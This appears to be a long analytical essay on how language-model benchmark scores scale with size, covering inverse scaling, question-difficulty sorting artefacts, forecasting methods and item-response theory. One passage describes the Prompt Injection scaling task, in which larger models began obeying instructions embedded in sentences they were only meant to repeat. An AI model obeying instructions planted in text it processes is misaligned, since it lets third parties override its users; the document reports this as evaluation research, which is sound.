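The prompt also affects how scores change with model size. When Zhang and colleagues gave models only the question, three of four model families got worse with size, but all four improved when the prompt included worked examples with written reasoning. The size of the effect isn't representative, because they drew their 100 test questions from a set where larger models clearly did better on the original versions. This makes the decline on the negated versions larger.

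There is less direct evidence for the contest's other tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models on all 11, using up to about five times the compute of the largest model in the contest. As scale increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and improved throughout on one. They suggested distractor tasks as the reason for the U shape, but called this speculative and did not test it. Even on the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

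Distractor tasks can make larger models worse, and NeQA is a fairly convincing example, but we don't know from this how many of MMLU's hard questions contain a distractor task. Wu and Lo illustrate the idea by listing the probabilities that models of different sizes give to the options of individual questions. A proper test would be to have people identify likely distractors without seeing the models' results, and then check whether the mid-sized models tend to choose them.

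### The analogy with double descent

For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent. In some experiments, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Performance on the easy groups likewise improves, declines and then improves again.

The evidence for a common cause is that the curves have similar shapes. The paper has no experiment that links the dip to how closely models fit their training data. It is also unclear where the critical size would be for a large language model, which usually doesn't fit its training text exactly. Double-descent experiments vary model size while keeping the training data fixed, whereas these 56 models differ in training data as well as size.

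A distractor task that models learn late could also explain the dip. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions they contain. McKenzie and colleagues found that models had learned to do this by about 10²¹ training FLOPs, but larger models did worse because they began to follow the instructions. This inverted U doesn't involve double descent, though no one has shown that MMLU's easy questions contain traps of this kind.

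### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It predicts the jump from models below the threshold:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty, using the models below the threshold, and separate easy from hard.
2. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy questions' scores as a function of log compute. It can bend several times, as an inverted U followed by a rise requires.
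3. Fit a polynomial of degree 2, a parabola, to the hard questions' scores.
4. Extend both curves beyond the threshold and average them.
5. Convert the averaged score into accuracy.

On MMLU, Persian-QA (questions in Persian) and arithmetic, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted where the jump begins and how performance rises afterwards more accurately than a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that researchers often fit to benchmark scores.

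A sigmoid is unlikely to do well in this comparison, because flat scores barely show where it will turn upward. Suppose a test has four options per question and the sigmoid has the discrimination used earlier, a = 2. If its midpoint is three units of ability away, the model now scores 25.2%. If the midpoint is six units away, the model scores 25.0%. Even with 14,042 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, which is too large to tell the two cases apart. Using a continuous score and separating the questions by difficulty gives a forecaster more information.

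However, much of the forecast comes from the choice of curves. A parabola that falls ever more slowly must eventually turn upward. Suppose four successive models score −0.60, −0.68, −0.72 and −0.74 on the hard questions. Each drop is half the previous one, so if this continues, the scores will level off at −0.76. But the best-fitting parabola turns upward right after the last model and predicts −0.61 three steps later, almost back to the first model's score. It would predict a recovery even on a task where larger models never recover.

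The degree-5 polynomial has six adjustable coefficients, so small changes in the last few scores can greatly change its predictions beyond the data. Both curves also eventually leave the range from −1 to 0. They are therefore suited only to short-range forecasts.

Converting to accuracy also loses information. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 26%, it answers correctly when the other three options get about 24.7% each, but incorrectly when one gets 30% and the other two get 22% each. Its score is −0.55 in both cases. Accuracy depends on how the wrong options share the remaining probability, which this score ignores.

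The most important setting chosen by hand is the threshold, which determines where the forecast's data end. Wu and Lo picked it after seeing the jump, but a forecaster working in advance wouldn't know that the latest model was the last one before a jump. Berti and colleagues raise the same concern about thresholds and difficulty levels identified in retrospect. Wu and Lo's paper includes robustness checks, but a better test would fix the degrees and the grouping rule, cut off the data at several earlier points, and record how often the method predicts a jump that doesn't happen.

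### How much of the pattern could come from sorting?

The results of the models below the threshold are used both to sort the questions and to draw the charts, which is the sorting error described in the previous section. My own calculation, below, shows how much of the pattern would appear if these models knew none of the answers.

Suppose these models all lean toward the same option on any given four-option question, perhaps because of the option's letter or length. That option is correct on a quarter of the questions. Larger models favour the same options, but more confidently. An evaluator sorts the questions into groups by the average scores of the first three models in this table. The fourth model, which is above the threshold, knows half the answers in each group and guesses like the third model on the rest.

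| Model | Probability of favoured option | "Easy" quarter | "Hard" three quarters | All | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 25% |
| Medium | 40% | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.57 | 25% |
| Large | 55% | −0.20 | −0.72 | −0.59 | 25% |
| Largest | 55% when guessing | −0.10 | −0.36 | −0.30 | 62.5% |

Scores on the "hard" questions follow a U-shaped curve as models get larger, even without a distractor task. They fall because the models become more confident in wrong guesses, then rise because the largest model has learned correct answers. Meanwhile, scores on the "easy" questions improve and offset most of the fall.

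The cancellation isn't extra evidence for opposite trends in learning. As long as accuracy is stuck at chance level, any group that does better than before must be balanced by others that do worse. The continuous score behaves almost the same way. Its average over a set of questions is

average score = −(1 − p̄)² − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average probability of the correct option and Var(p) its variance over the questions. For guessing models p̄ stays at 25%, so the average only falls slightly as their confidence grows.

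In Wu and Lo's data, scores on easy questions get worse before the final rise. Growing confidence can't produce that dip, since scores on easy questions improve at every step in the table.

The dip on "easy" questions could be a real decline, but it could also be a change in how models guess. Suppose another model is as confident as the large one, but the options it favours are unrelated to those the other models favour. It would score −0.59 on both groups, down from the large model's −0.20 on "easy" questions and up from −0.72 on "hard" ones, while accuracy stayed at 25%. The dip would appear even if this model had been among those used to sort the questions, provided that most of the others still guessed in the old way. So sorting the questions, combined with a change in how models guess, could produce all the group trends below the threshold.

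Grouping the questions doesn't affect the jump in the aggregate score. Models above the threshold answer more questions correctly.

### Do weak models guess like this?

Guessing habits can be extreme. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports that Cloe, a compressed model, answered "A" on 13,852 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and scored 23%. Its uncompressed teacher model answered "D" 59% of the time. If most of the models used for sorting behaved like Cloe, the "easy" group would be mostly questions whose answer is A. A model that preferred D would then seem to get worse at easy questions. Cloe wasn't among the 56 models, so its results show only that such habits exist and can differ between related models.

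Many small models also have trouble with the multiple-choice format. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) covers 26 small open models and reports that 65% of them were very unlikely to reply with a letter. Of those that responded properly, 70% to 75% gave answers that depended on the order of the options.

A weak model may also have the knowledge to answer a question but fail to choose the right letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines three Chinchilla models on six MMLU topics. The 7-billion-parameter model seemed to have some of the relevant knowledge when the researchers scored the text of the answers, but it couldn't reliably pick the matching letter. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance on a task that required no knowledge, just choosing the letter next to a given word or symbol.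 Part of MMLU's plateau may therefore come from the answer format rather than from opposing trends on easy and hard questions.

Another reason for caution is that, in Wu and Lo's appendix, the hard groups lose their U shape when performance is measured by accuracy instead of the continuous score. This would happen if models kept the same guesses but grew more confident in them. In the table above, for example, the medium and large models both get 0% of the "hard" questions right, but the continuous score drops from −0.64 for the medium model to −0.72 for the large one. If mid-sized models were switching from random guesses to a tempting wrong answer, accuracy should fall as well. The evidence isn't decisive, because sorting already lowers accuracy on the hard groups, which leaves little room for it to fall further.

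Using separate models for sorting and plotting, as the previous section suggested, would remove the effect of luck in individual models. That effect can be large. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examines whether added instructions, called skills, help AI agents. In cases where agents had done well without a skill, adding one seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points. In separate trials not used to select the cases, the drop was only 0.5 points.

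But splitting the models doesn't help if both halves share biases. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions using 122 models, and the estimates hardly changed when any one of 17 developers was left out. This suggests that no single developer has much influence on the estimates, but the test wouldn't reveal a preference common to all of them. For the MMLU result, I would shuffle the answer options several times, average each model's probabilities over the orders, and sort the questions by difficulty using models that don't appear in the chart. If the easy groups still dipped, letter preferences and individual luck would be unlikely explanations.

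### Other tasks and later work

Wu and Lo also grouped questions by difficulty on tasks without an emergent jump. These tasks are a useful comparison because Wu and Lo's explanation of the plateau requires the two trends to offset each other for a while. If scores on the easy questions improve fast enough to outweigh any decline on the hard ones, there should be no plateau. However, the comparison doesn't rule out that the sorting itself produced the trends, unless the models used to sort the questions are different from those plotted.

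The study mostly covers multiple-choice questions, and Berti and colleagues caution that the trends may not hold for tasks where models write their own answers. Open-ended questions have no fixed set of wrong options for a model to favor. Scores on hard open-ended questions also start near zero, so a decline is much harder to see.

I found no direct replication or rebuttal from 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison is ByteDance's work on clustering questions, in which Xu and colleagues report that success rates on most questions rise steadily with model size. That doesn't fit widespread U-shapes. But they measured success rates from written answers, not the probabilities of options, and their models were much more alike than the 56 models here. Both findings could be right if the declines are mainly changes in the probabilities of multiple-choice options.

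Irregular scaling is common for whole tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, the irregularities included larger models doing worse, performance changing direction and sudden breakthroughs. So it can't always be assumed that every item curve rises, but results for whole tasks don't show whether easy and hard questions move in opposite directions.

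A U-shape can also come from luck in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models trained on a counting task from different random starting points. As the models got wider, average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of runs that reached at least 50% accuracy fell and then recovered. Among those runs, performance improved steadily. Developers usually release only one full training run of a large model at each size, so readers can't tell from a chart of released models whether a decline is typical or comes from a few unlucky runs.

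Researchers have recently looked for inverse scaling with the length of a model's reasoning instead of its size. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. When the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark tested. Without that material, they were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. If it did, a benchmark score could stall as developers allow more reasoning, because gains on straightforward questions could offset losses on misleading ones.

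## How do item-response models recover the difficulty profile?

The difficulty profiles so far came from invented examples. On a real benchmark, nobody knows the items' difficulties or the models' abilities in advance. Evaluators have only a record of which models solved which items, and an item-response model estimates both from that record. The procedure has six steps:

1. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each item.
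2. Estimate all abilities and difficulties together.
3. Fix the origin and unit of the scale.
4. Check how well the fitted curves match the results.
5. Plot the difficulty profile next to the models' abilities.
6. Average the fitted item curves and compare the predicted aggregate score with the observed one.

### The table of results

In the simplest table, a cell is 1 if the model solved the item and 0 if it failed. If models had several attempts, the cell is a success rate.

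A table of results can contain much less information than its size suggests. In the five-item benchmark from the first section, models A, B and C all solve items 1 and 2 and all fail item 5, so these items don't help rank the models. Model C solves both remaining items, so it is the strongest, but the table puts no upper limit on its ability. Of those two items, A solves only item 3 and B solves only item 4, so a fit to all 15 results can show that A and B are equally able and that items 3 and 4 are equally hard.

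Sun and colleagues check for this problem before fitting. For each item, they compute 4p(1 − p), where p is the item's success rate over all models. This value is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 0 if every model passes or every model fails. They require the average over items to be at least 0.3. If all items had the same success rate, that rate would have to be between 8% and 92%. They also apply the formula to the models' scores and limit how often the results may contradict the overall ranking of models and items.

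The gap benchmark shows why both averages are necessary. Models on its plateau score 50%, so the average over models is close to 1. But nearly all of them solve each easy item and nearly all fail each hard one, so the average over items is close to 0. A fit therefore also needs models from before and after the stall.

Near-copies of the same model add little information. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) limits this redundancy by using 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all correlate below 0.8 with one another.

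### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

If Yᵢⱼ is 1 when model i solves item j and Pᵢⱼ is the chance of success on the item curve, the fit looks for the parameters that maximise

log-likelihood = Σᵢ Σⱼ [Yᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + (1 − Yᵢⱼ) log(1 − Pᵢⱼ)]

A curve fits better when it gives a higher probability to the observed results. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the curves by alternating between abilities and items. They start from rough values, hold the items fixed and find the best ability for each model. Then they hold the abilities fixed, find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item, and rescale. They repeat the cycle until the values settle. The result may not be the best possible fit, because the procedure can get stuck at a solution that no single step improves.

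Estimating each model's ability separately also adds an unknown for every new model, so errors in the item parameters can persist even as the number of models grows. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids this by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve and averaging over that distribution. But real collections of models often form clusters, with many weak models and a few strong ones.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

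The fit can't determine the scale's origin or unit, so we also have to choose them. The predictions stay the same if we shift every θ and b by the same amount, or if we divide every θ and b by a positive number s and multiply every a by s. A common choice is to give a reference group of models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That group must stay the same over time. If an evaluator re-centred the scale on each year's new models, their average ability would be 0 every year and the chart would show no progress.

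*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimates model abilities from −2.02 to 3.14 and MMLU question difficulties from −5.00 to 7.12. It also splits the models at random into two groups of 500 and fits each group separately. The two sets of difficulties correlate at 0.992, so random variation in which models are sampled has little effect. But both groups draw on the same few dozen model families, so the check doesn't show whether the same questions would be hard for a different kind of model.

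### One, two or three parameters

| Variant | Item curve | Estimated for each item |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | σ(θ − b) | Difficulty |
| Two-parameter | σ(a(θ − b)) | Difficulty and discrimination |
| Three-parameter | c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)) | Difficulty, discrimination and chance level |

The one-parameter model needs the least data. When every model has answered every question, it ranks them exactly as their aggregate scores do. The two-parameter version gives more weight to questions with high discrimination, so two models with the same score can have different abilities. Takayama and Shimizu found such differences on MMLU's questions about government and politics. When they plotted ability against average score, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band, and the bands nearly merged once they weighted each question by its discrimination.

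The third parameter, the chance level, matters when some models are guessing. If every model guesses on a four-option item, the success rate is 25% at all abilities. A curve with a chance level of 0.25 fits this data if the item's difficulty is far above every model's ability. Without a chance level, the curve has to approach zero for weak models, so it can fit only by being almost flat. A discrimination of 0.2 with a difficulty of 5.5 gives 25% at θ = 0, and so does a discrimination of 0.1 with a difficulty of 11, which makes the estimated difficulty nearly arbitrary.

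Takayama and Shimizu fitted curves with no chance level, and many items came out flat. The fitted discrimination was exactly zero for 121 of 270 questions in high-school mathematics and 58 of 100 in college mathematics, compared with 5 of 193 in government and politics. These items have no difficulty estimate. The mathematics items are probably flat because few of the models could answer them. If so, the fit loses many of the hard questions that could cause a later jump.

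Leaving out the chance level can also create false patterns. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, stronger models at first seemed to lose much more on technical questions that require longer chains of reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to reasoning depth. But weak models can't fall far, because guessing keeps them near 25%. Simulated models that guessed but had no such weakness produced a correlation of −0.90. Once the curve included a chance level of 25%, only a small effect remained.

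The third parameter makes little difference on open questions or when all the models are well above chance. It is impossible to estimate unless some models are weak enough to guess, so without such models it is safer to set it to one divided by the number of options.

### How much an item can reveal

Statisticians measure how much an item reveals about a model's ability by its Fisher information. Without guessing, this is

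I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

If we add up the information from all items, one divided by the square root of the total is approximately the standard error of the ability estimate. With guessing, the formula becomes

I(θ) = a² · ((P − c)/(1 − c))² · (1 − P)/P

Here is the information that five items with a = 2 provide about a model with θ = 3:

| Difficulty b | P without guessing | Information | Information with c = 0.25 |
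|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.420 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 0.420 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.010 | below 0.001 |

Items that nearly all models of a given ability pass, or nearly all fail, add almost no information about that ability. Guessing removes the most information from hard items, because a correct answer to a hard four-option question is often luck. An item one unit above the model's ability loses 74% of its information to guessing, while an item one unit below loses 27%.

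If all items have the same discrimination a and the guessing parameter is zero, the total information equals a · N · S′(θ), where N is the number of items and S′(θ) is the slope of the aggregate score at ability θ. So a benchmark measures ability least precisely where its score stalls. With 200 items, the standard error of the ability estimate at θ = 3 is 0.71 on the gap benchmark, 0.12 on the even benchmark and 0.07 on the cluster benchmark.

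A stalled benchmark provides little evidence about whether ability kept growing during the stall. In the extreme case, where every model on the plateau solves all the easy items and none of the hard ones, the fit can't even determine how far apart the two groups are in difficulty, because any sufficiently large gap matches the results. Evidence of steady growth then has to come from other benchmarks or from training compute.

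### Comparing predicted and observed scores

Plotting the difficulty profile next to the models' abilities shows whether the models are in a gap between question difficulties or a cluster of them. Averaging the fitted item curves gives the predicted aggregate curve S(θ). Under the one-parameter model, the predicted number of correct answers for each model equals the actual number at the best fit, so agreement between predicted and observed scores is not evidence for the curve. Takayama and Shimizu make the corresponding point about the two-parameter model, in which the predicted and observed averages weighted by discrimination must agree.

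A real test needs results that the fit hasn't used. An evaluator can estimate a model's ability from half of the items and predict its score on the other half. To test for a composition effect, the evaluator can instead fit a straight line to ability as a function of log compute and put the abilities from that line into S(θ).

Suppose abilities on the gap benchmark rise by one unit for each tenfold increase in compute, and the line gives θ = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for five models. The predicted scores are 49%, 50%, 51%, 56% and 75%. If the observed scores are similar, steady growth and an uneven profile explain the stall and the jump. If they are instead 49%, 50%, 75%, 94% and 99%, the third model has an ability of 6 rather than the predicted 4, and the profile alone can't explain the jump.

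Even a straight line depends on the assumption that the response curve is logistic. The curve's shape determines how far apart two abilities are, so a curve with longer or shorter tails would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The distortion would probably be largest inside a gap in question difficulty, where few results constrain the scale.

### Items that no model has solved

Suppose three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 all fail an item with a discrimination of 2 and no chance of guessing.

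| Assumed difficulty b | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 43.2% |
| 4 | 86.3% |
| 5 | 97.9% |
| 6 | 99.7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

If no model solves an item, a higher assumed difficulty always fits the results better, so the best estimate is infinite. The results make a difficulty below 2 unlikely, but 5 and 10 fit almost equally well. If every model solves an item, a lower difficulty always fits better, so the best estimate is negative infinity.

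Software often reports a finite difficulty anyway, because many fits include a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing any results about which difficulties are plausible. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, the item's most likely difficulty is 2.4 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, 3.8 if it is 3, and 4.9 if it is 10. A new model with an ability of 4 would then have a 96%, 61% or 14% chance of solving the item. These forecasts differ only because of the prior, since the results are the same in all three cases.

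An item-response model can explain a past stall because later models have solved the hard items, which shows how hard they were. It can't predict when the next jump will come if that depends on items no model has solved. The difficulty of those items has to be estimated from data outside the table of results, such as people's success rates or similar questions that models have already solved.

A question's wording is a weak predictor of its difficulty. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, a language encoder that read the question and its options explained 12.7% of the variation in difficulty on questions it hadn't seen. The subject alone explained 13.5%, and the two combined explained 16.0%. Difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24, so a prediction for a single question that uses both still has a typical error of about 2.05. The average difficulty of a large group of similar questions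 may be easier to predict.

### What repeated sampling and token probabilities add

Repeated attempts can give an "unsolved" item a finite difficulty. On the gap benchmark, a model with an ability of 3 solves each hard item two or three times in 1,000 attempts. Inverting the item curve gives

b = θ + ln((1 − p)/p)/a

where p is the success rate. For p = 0.25% and a = 2, the difficulty is 6, so an evaluator could locate the hard cluster, and with it the coming jump, while the score was still stuck at 50%. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts extends the range by about 2.3/a, or 1.15 units here.

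The calculation requires the discrimination, a, which we can't estimate from one model's success rate. If a were 1 instead of 2, the same success rate would imply a difficulty of 9. We could estimate a by also testing a second model with an ability of 2, but it would succeed only once in about 3,000 attempts. The method also relies on the logistic curve being accurate at success rates far below 1%. If a model still fails every time, we can again find only a lower limit on the difficulty.

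Running the same models more times doesn't substitute for testing more models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) applies item-response theory to METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task agree much more often than independent runs would, so the fit gives less weight to model–task pairs with many runs.

Evaluators can also get detail from the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which they can read from its output tokens. Truong and colleagues fit these probabilities with a method they call Beta-IRT. In a simulation with 100 items and the one-parameter curve, it recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two models, while a fit to right-or-wrong answers needed at least 64 models. The simulation was a best case, because its probabilities differed from the curve by only about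 one percentage point. Real models deviate far more, for example because one is better at history and another at chemistry.

Takayama and Shimizu's simulations are less extreme. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 right-or-wrong models. Errors still shrank only with the square root of the number of models, so halving the errors took four times as many models. Adding right-or-wrong models to 100 models with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the fit gave the noisier right-or-wrong answers equal weight.

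Probabilities and right-or-wrong answers may not measure the same thing. For 22 models, Takayama and Shimizu had both probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. Estimated abilities tended to be higher with the HELM answers. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring, since counting each model's most probable option as its answer brought the two sources much closer together. If older models had only probabilities and newer ones only right-or-wrong answers, the switch could look like a jump in ability. Many recent models reason before they answer, so they have no simple probability for the correct option.

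### Item Response Scaling Laws

Truong and colleagues used these methods to forecast benchmark scores from training compute. Their 6,612 checkpoints come from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of data. All of them answered the same 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the models trained on five of the data mixtures.
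2. Test the models from the other 20 mixtures on only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question to be informative at the current estimate of the model's ability.
3. Fit a straight line through ability against the logarithm of compute for each mixture.
4. Extend the line to the largest model size.
5. Put the predicted ability into all the item curves and average them to get the benchmark score.

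Fifty questions on each of ten benchmarks add up to 500, or 1.3% of the total. The paper's claim of a 99.9% reduction would be right only if 50 questions covered all ten benchmarks together. Either way, the reduction doesn't account for step 1, which needs about 1,300 answers per question.

The straight line is also based on only some of the checkpoints. Truong and colleagues fitted it to the final checkpoint at each model size, which gives at most 14 points per mixture.

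They compared the forecasts with those of a conventional two-step method, which predicts a model's loss from compute and then converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. For all 190 pairs of the 20 data mixtures, they checked whether each method correctly predicted which mixture would give the better billion-parameter model.

| Benchmarks | Result for Beta-IRT |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | About as good as the conventional method applied to probabilities |
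| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | More reliable than the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No predictable trend |

The cluster benchmark, where all difficulties are identical, provides three times as much information at θ = 3 as the even one, so similar difficulties don't by themselves reduce information. Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to items that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination. But the low information they report for BoolQ and HellaSwag across the whole range of abilities suggests low discrimination rather than similar difficulties. That would fit with models that were mostly guessing.

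Ranking data mixtures is also a different task from predicting a jump, which an experiment by Truong and colleagues comes closer to testing. They split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated abilities from the easy half alone, and predicted scores on the hard half with small errors. Abilities estimated from ARC Easy likewise predicted scores on ARC Challenge, and they correlate at 0.99 with those estimated from ARC Challenge itself. These results support the idea that ability carries over from easy to hard questions. However, the researchers knew how difficult the hard questions were because other models had already answered them, and a forecaster facing unsolved questions would lack those difficulty estimates.

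The paper also covers repeated attempts, using 12 models and 120 questions with up to 2,500 attempts each. With only 50 attempts per question, the item-response method predicted success after many attempts more accurately than averaging the observed success rates, for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging does worse because it treats a question as impossible when every attempt fails, which happens 78% of the time in 50 attempts at a question with a 0.5% success rate. The item-response method can also use other models' results on the same question. But Truong and colleagues first removed questions with extremely low success rates, and those questions matter most after many attempts.

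They acknowledge that the method is restricted to established benchmarks because it needs item difficulties estimated from earlier models. They add that difficulties estimated under one test set-up may not hold under another.

### Are common benchmarks too easy?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks with a method called PSN-IRT. One neural network estimates the models' abilities and another estimates the items' parameters. Each item has four parameters: difficulty, discrimination, chance level and feasibility, which is the highest success rate any model can reach on that item. On results left out of the fit, PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of answers, compared with 72% for the same curve fitted by maximum likelihood.

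Zhou and colleagues find that item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the ability of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 is well above 3.0. They conclude that even the hardest questions are far too easy for the strongest models.

That conclusion is doubtful. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 3 should solve it 98% of the time, unless the item's feasibility is low. Yet Zhou and colleagues say that many models still struggle with TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond, which cover mathematical and scientific theorems, factual knowledge and graduate-level science. Low feasibility can account for these failures, but when every model fails an item, high difficulty explains the result equally well, and the data don't show which is responsible. The three benchmarks with the highest average difficulty also have the lowest feasibility, which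 is what confusing the two would produce. Some of these questions may just have been hard, although Zhou and colleagues read low feasibility as a sign of bad design. Results from newer models could help separate the two, since those models should solve hard questions more often than faulty ones.

The fit also estimates four parameters for each item from the results of only 12 models, eight strong and four weak. Twelve right-or-wrong results can form at most 4,096 patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must be indistinguishable from one another. When Zhou and colleagues refitted the method to a random half of the items, the difficulties correlated with the original ones at only 0.74, although the same models had answered the same questions. A few strong and a few weak models are also a poor match for a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues tested this type of neural network along with other methods.

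Zhou and colleagues' findings on separability are more useful. They measured each item's headroom, the slope of its curve at the best model's ability. A benchmark's average headroom indicates how fast its score would rise if the best model improved a little. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA had the most headroom, and GSM8K and ARC Challenge the least. But low headroom can mean either that the top models have mastered the benchmark or that their ability falls in a gap between easier and harder questions, and the fit can't reliably distinguish the two with so few models.

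Zhou and colleagues also selected the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information and compared how those items ranked strong models with a ranking based on human preferences. The rank correlation was 0.90, versus 0.24 when all items were used. These values correspond to 20 and 13 correctly ordered pairs out of 21, so the comparison covers only about seven models. Selecting the items with the highest discrimination instead gave all the strong models nearly identical scores, because those items mainly separate strong models from weak ones. An item is useful for comparing top models only if its difficulty is also close to their ability.

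### More than one ability

All these methods place models on a single scale, although models can be good at different things. Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities. With two, an item curve could be

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k)

where a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each ability and k sets how hard it is overall.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, fits an item-response model to 100 language models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit produced two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without using any information about what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension.

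BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the whole benchmark. That baseline is weak because it ignores differences in question difficulty. A one-dimensional item-response model would have been a better comparison, since part of the gain probably comes from modeling difficulty and not from the second ability. According to Ai2, the plain average score ranked models on held-out questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. The models in the study all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

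A single ability scale approximates MMLU results well, but it fits poorly when a collection of benchmarks mixes tests of knowledge with tests of refusal. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) needed three abilities to explain 77% of the variation between 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Within MMLU, by contrast, ability on technical subjects correlates at 0.965 with ability on the others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* finds that two dimensions predict held-out answers better than one, but the log-likelihood improves by only 243.6 over about 700,000 answers, or 0.0003 per answer.

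Several abilities also change what a gap in the difficulty profile means. Suppose half of a benchmark tests mathematics and half tests foreign languages, and all the items are equally hard for a model that is equally good at both. Here are four successive models, with a discrimination of 2:

| Model | Mathematics ability | Language ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 50% |
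| 3 | 5 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 99.9% |

The score stalls and then jumps because the developer worked on mathematics first. A one-dimensional fit would rate the language items as much harder than the mathematics items. It would describe these four models well but fail on models from a developer who started with languages. Fitting the item-response model separately to each developer's systems would reveal the problem if the items' order of difficulty differed between developers.

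Item curves can even slope downward along some dimensions. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and BenchMIRT treats failure to provide it as the desired result. WMDP scores correlate at −0.89 with general reasoning. An average of WMDP and a reasoning benchmark could therefore stall or even fall while models got better at reasoning. A difficulty profile on a single scale with rising item curves can't produce a fall.

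## Do common capability scales remove the effect?

A benchmark can measure progress only over the range of difficulty its items cover. Two widely used scales are meant to get around this limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, and METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Both can keep rising while a single benchmark stalls, but both depend on which tests they include. Critics also dispute whether equal steps on either scale mean equal progress.

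### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, uses one formula for every model and benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter item curve applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item.

A single item's slope is its discrimination, but a benchmark's slope also depends on how widely its items' difficulties vary. With a slope of 2, the formula is exact for the cluster benchmark from earlier, where all items are equally hard. The even benchmark's items have the same discrimination but vary widely in difficulty, and a slope of 0.8 reproduces its scores to within about 3 points. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can separate models over a wider range.

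The paper fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit needs only average scores, which developers publish far more often than item-level results. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the paper sets WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, instead assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort.

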